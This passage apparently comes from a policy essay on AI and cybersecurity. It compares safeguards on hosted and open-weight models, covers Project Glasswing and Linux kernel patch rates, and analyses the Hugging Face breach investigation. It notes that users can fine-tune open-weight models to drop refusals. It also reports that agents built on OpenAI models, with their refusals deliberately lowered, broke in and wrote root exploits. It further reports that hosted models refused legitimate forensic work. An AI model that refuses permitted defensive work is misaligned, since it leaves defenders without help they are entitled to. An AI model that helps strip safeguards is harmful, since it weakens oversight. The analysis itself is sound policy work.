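Safeguards fail for much the same reason. Anthropic's classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, where users can't remove them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out any separate filter. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the user can train it further to comply. Saxe expects this to be trivial with GLM-5.2.

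The Cobalt Strike campaign suggests one remedy. If criminals rent GLM-5.2 from black-market hosts, as Saxe predicts, police could seize those hosts' servers and might find customer records on them. Police can also take down the servers that attackers use to control victims' machines, regardless of the model involved. But a victim's computer never has to contact the machine that runs the model, so a private copy is much harder to find than a Cobalt Strike server.

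| Remedy | Published tool | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Stops an exploit for one flaw on machines with the patch. Doesn't stop a general tool such as Cobalt Strike. | Removes one flaw at a time, and the model can look for others. The provider can also block a known bypass for all users at once. | Removes one flaw at a time, and the model can look for others. Nobody can force users to update the model. |
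| Signatures | Work well against copied code, less well once attackers alter it. | Can catch familiar behavior, but often miss newly written code. | Same as for a hosted model. |
| License enforcement | Helped against pirated Cobalt Strike. Offers little against free tools. | The provider can enforce its terms by ending access. | Offers almost nothing under a license as permissive as GLM-5.2's. |
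| Account bans | Don't affect downloaded copies. | Work until the attacker gets another account. | Possible only if the attacker rents the model from a host. |
| Logging | The toolmaker normally sees nothing. | The provider can see requests and answers. | Nobody else sees private use. |
| Recall | Impossible once people have copies. | Took about a day in June 2026. | Impossible once people have copies. |

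An open-weight model has all the control problems of a free tool, and patching one software flaw hinders the model less than it hinders a Metasploit module. A hosted model is easier to control than an open-weight model or a free tool, provided nobody steals its weights.

### Patching the flaws instead

An attacker with a model still needs a flaw to exploit. If defenders fixed flaws faster than attackers could exploit them with models, it would matter much less that nobody can recall released models. Project Glasswing gave defenders an early chance to try this.

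Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May on the project's first weeks. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had assessed 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

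Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Others were overloaded, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes the 455 flaws not yet patched.

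Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. The company now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can check the details against the fingerprint when it reveals a flaw. The fingerprints make the record harder to falsify but do not speed up repairs.

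The 90-day explanation no longer applies to the older reports. Anthropic's public tally listed 1,596 reported flaws in May and 629 patched by November 2. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of those flaws in more than five months. Some of the early reports may have been duplicates, and Anthropic doesn't know about every patch. But false alarms can't explain most of the shortfall. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the flaws reported by November, and even if every patch was for one of those, about two thirds of them would still have been unpatched.

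Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, according to Anthropic's dashboard, so much of the delay seems to come after someone reads the report. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, which searches a customer's code and suggests fixes, people used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. They did this with Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the patching was faster largely because companies didn't have to wait for volunteers.

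The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows how quickly a large open-source project can publish fixes. Its developers assign a catalog number, called a CVE, to every qualifying security fix, so the monthly CVE totals roughly match the number of security fixes. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* reports about 50 a week in 2025. Spengler (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, counted 177 in March 2026, 378 in April and 892 in the first four weeks of May. A few earlier months had comparable totals, but only because developers were adding old fixes to the catalog.

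Linux kernel developers published another 432 CVEs within two days in July (Schaumann, 2026, *432 Linux kernel CVEs*). In October they patched more than 1,000 flaws, according to a speech by the NCSC chief, reported by Martin. That is between four and five times the 2025 rate.

These flaws are mostly low-priority and often in old or obscure driver code, according to the Linux news site Phoronix, quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*. But the kernel's developers have shown that they can repair far more flaws than they used to.

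Those repairs then have to reach users. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Linux version Ubuntu, has moved to a two-week update cycle to deliver them faster. In July, Microsoft released fixes for 570 flaws in one day, almost three times the previous record. A company that used to test each important patch before installing it can't easily test hundreds at once. It can install them untested and risk an outage, or wait and remain exposed.

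Some machines never get the patches. The NCSC's chief criticized organizations that keep using systems their makers no longer support and delay upgrades to save money. The agency says even state-linked hackers often get in because an available patch was not installed promptly. A rapid search for flaws can make the oldest machines less safe, because fixing a flaw in newer software may reveal it to anyone attacking an old system that shares the same code.

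### Whether the flaws run out

Patching would be a more satisfying answer if the supply of flaws ran down. Suppose that programmers add b new flaws to a system each month, and that defenders find and fix a share r of all the flaws in it. The number of flaws stops changing when the fixes equal the additions, which happens at

b / r.

If programmers add 100 flaws a month and defenders fix 1% of existing flaws a month, the total settles at 10,000, and each flaw lasts an average of 100 months. If better tools let defenders fix 10% a month, the total falls to about 3,500 after a year and eventually to 1,000, and the average flaw lasts only 10 months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the total can shrink greatly without reaching zero. If AI then wrote code ten times as fast with the same error rate, the total would return to 10,000.

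We can't tell from the kernel's totals whether its supply of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. A rising count could mean that defenders are using up a limited supply or that more people are searching an enormous one. A count that fell while people searched just as hard would be better evidence of depletion. Curl came closest to this when Mythos Preview found little after months of searches by other AI tools, but later searches found a few more flaws.

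OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel gives some idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found 1,724 flaws and, for 948 of them, wrote exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The project cost $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per full-control exploit. The models searched only the 2.8 million lines they considered most promising, about 7% of the code. The rest probably contains fewer flaws per line, but there is 13 times as much of it.

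About a third of the Linux kernel flaws that OpenAI's model found were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If OpenAI's search was independent of everyone else's, that overlap suggests other people had found about a third of the findable flaws in that code. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, when attackers and defenders each find a third of the flaws, only the attackers know about 22% of the total. That share peaks at 25%, when each side finds half. On this rough estimate, the kernel is near, but not past, the point where defenders' gains should start to outweigh attackers'.

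The searches were probably not independent, however, because similar AI models tend to notice similar flaws. If so, the overlap overstates how much of the stock people have found. But such overlap also favors defenders, as Garfinkel and Dafoe noted. In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Linux creator Linus Torvalds tells people who find a bug with AI that "100 other people also found it with AI," and he sees little point in keeping such bugs on a private list. His remark implies almost complete overlap. An overlap of one third is far lower, though well above the 12.7% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found in 2017.

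AI can also help write the fixes. BestHub's *Linux Kernel Maintainers Overwhelmed by AI‑Generated Reports, 5‑10 Daily* reports that the kernel team tried AI-generated patches and found that two thirds apply cleanly, meaning they fit into the existing code but aren't necessarily correct. One maintainer hopes developers will eventually clear old bugs faster than new ones appear, while critics worry hurried fixes will break other things. By November, one part of the kernel had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. This is encouraging because writing fixes is one of the steps that have held up open-source projects in Glasswing.

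Defenders can make attacks harder without finding every flaw. OpenAI's exploits worked on ordinary versions of Linux with standard protections, but only 21 full-control exploits worked in the more restricted system that Google uses for a hacking competition. An attacker needs just one, but an organization that can't install a thousand patches a month might still be able to copy some of those restrictions.

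### What restriction costs defenders

The fourth premise of the precedent argument is that restriction mainly burdens defenders, because attackers get around it. The standard example is now the investigation at Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke in.

The investigators wanted AI to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the order of the attack, identify the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant giving a model the attackers' actual commands and exploit code. The hosted models they tried first blocked those requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

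*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the blocked requests went to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Anthropic deliberately has its safeguards block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also admits that the classifier it added after the June order flags more harmless programming requests. Nobody has shown that this classifier caused the refusals at Hugging Face, and Opus also refused requests there.

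David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, cited the case as proof that safeguards had harmed defense. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code during an attack (both quoted in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue runs a business built on open models, but the company's own account is more restrained. In it, Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

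The case is strong evidence that safeguards can hinder legitimate defenders, since they got in the way of one who needed help urgently. It gives much less support to the other half of the premise, that attackers can get around them. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its own models' refusals for a test, so no outside attacker had found a way around them. Hugging Face had first suspected that the attacker had evaded a hosted model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open model.

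GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyze the logs, although it was far behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The case therefore also does not show that defenders need the strongest models to be released with open weights. Defenders who keep a copy of GLM-5.2 can do this work whether or not anyone releases a more dangerous model.

Providers can also make exceptions for people they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. This seems better than removing the safeguards for everyone, but only if defenders get approval before they need it, because a small company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday can't wait to be verified.

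Access to the strongest models was much narrower. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners on top of the original 50, and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. At most about one in a thousand of them had access then.

Saxe wants AI companies and governments to give defenders wide access to hosted models, even if attackers sometimes reach them too. Saxe found it perverse that the government had shut down a closely monitored model in the same month that Z.ai released one nobody could monitor. The Glasswing record weakens part of this argument, since many defenders could not keep up with the flaws they already knew about. But some of the work defenders most need help with, such as checking their own networks and investigating break-ins, doesn't depend on volunteers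 patching software.

A restriction harms defenders less when it targets attackers precisely. Fortra and its partners acted against servers that criminals were using, and legitimate testers kept the tool. The June order cut off every user of two models because Anthropic couldn't separate the people the government was worried about from everyone else. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, but defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks, while attackers could still download Kimi K2.7.
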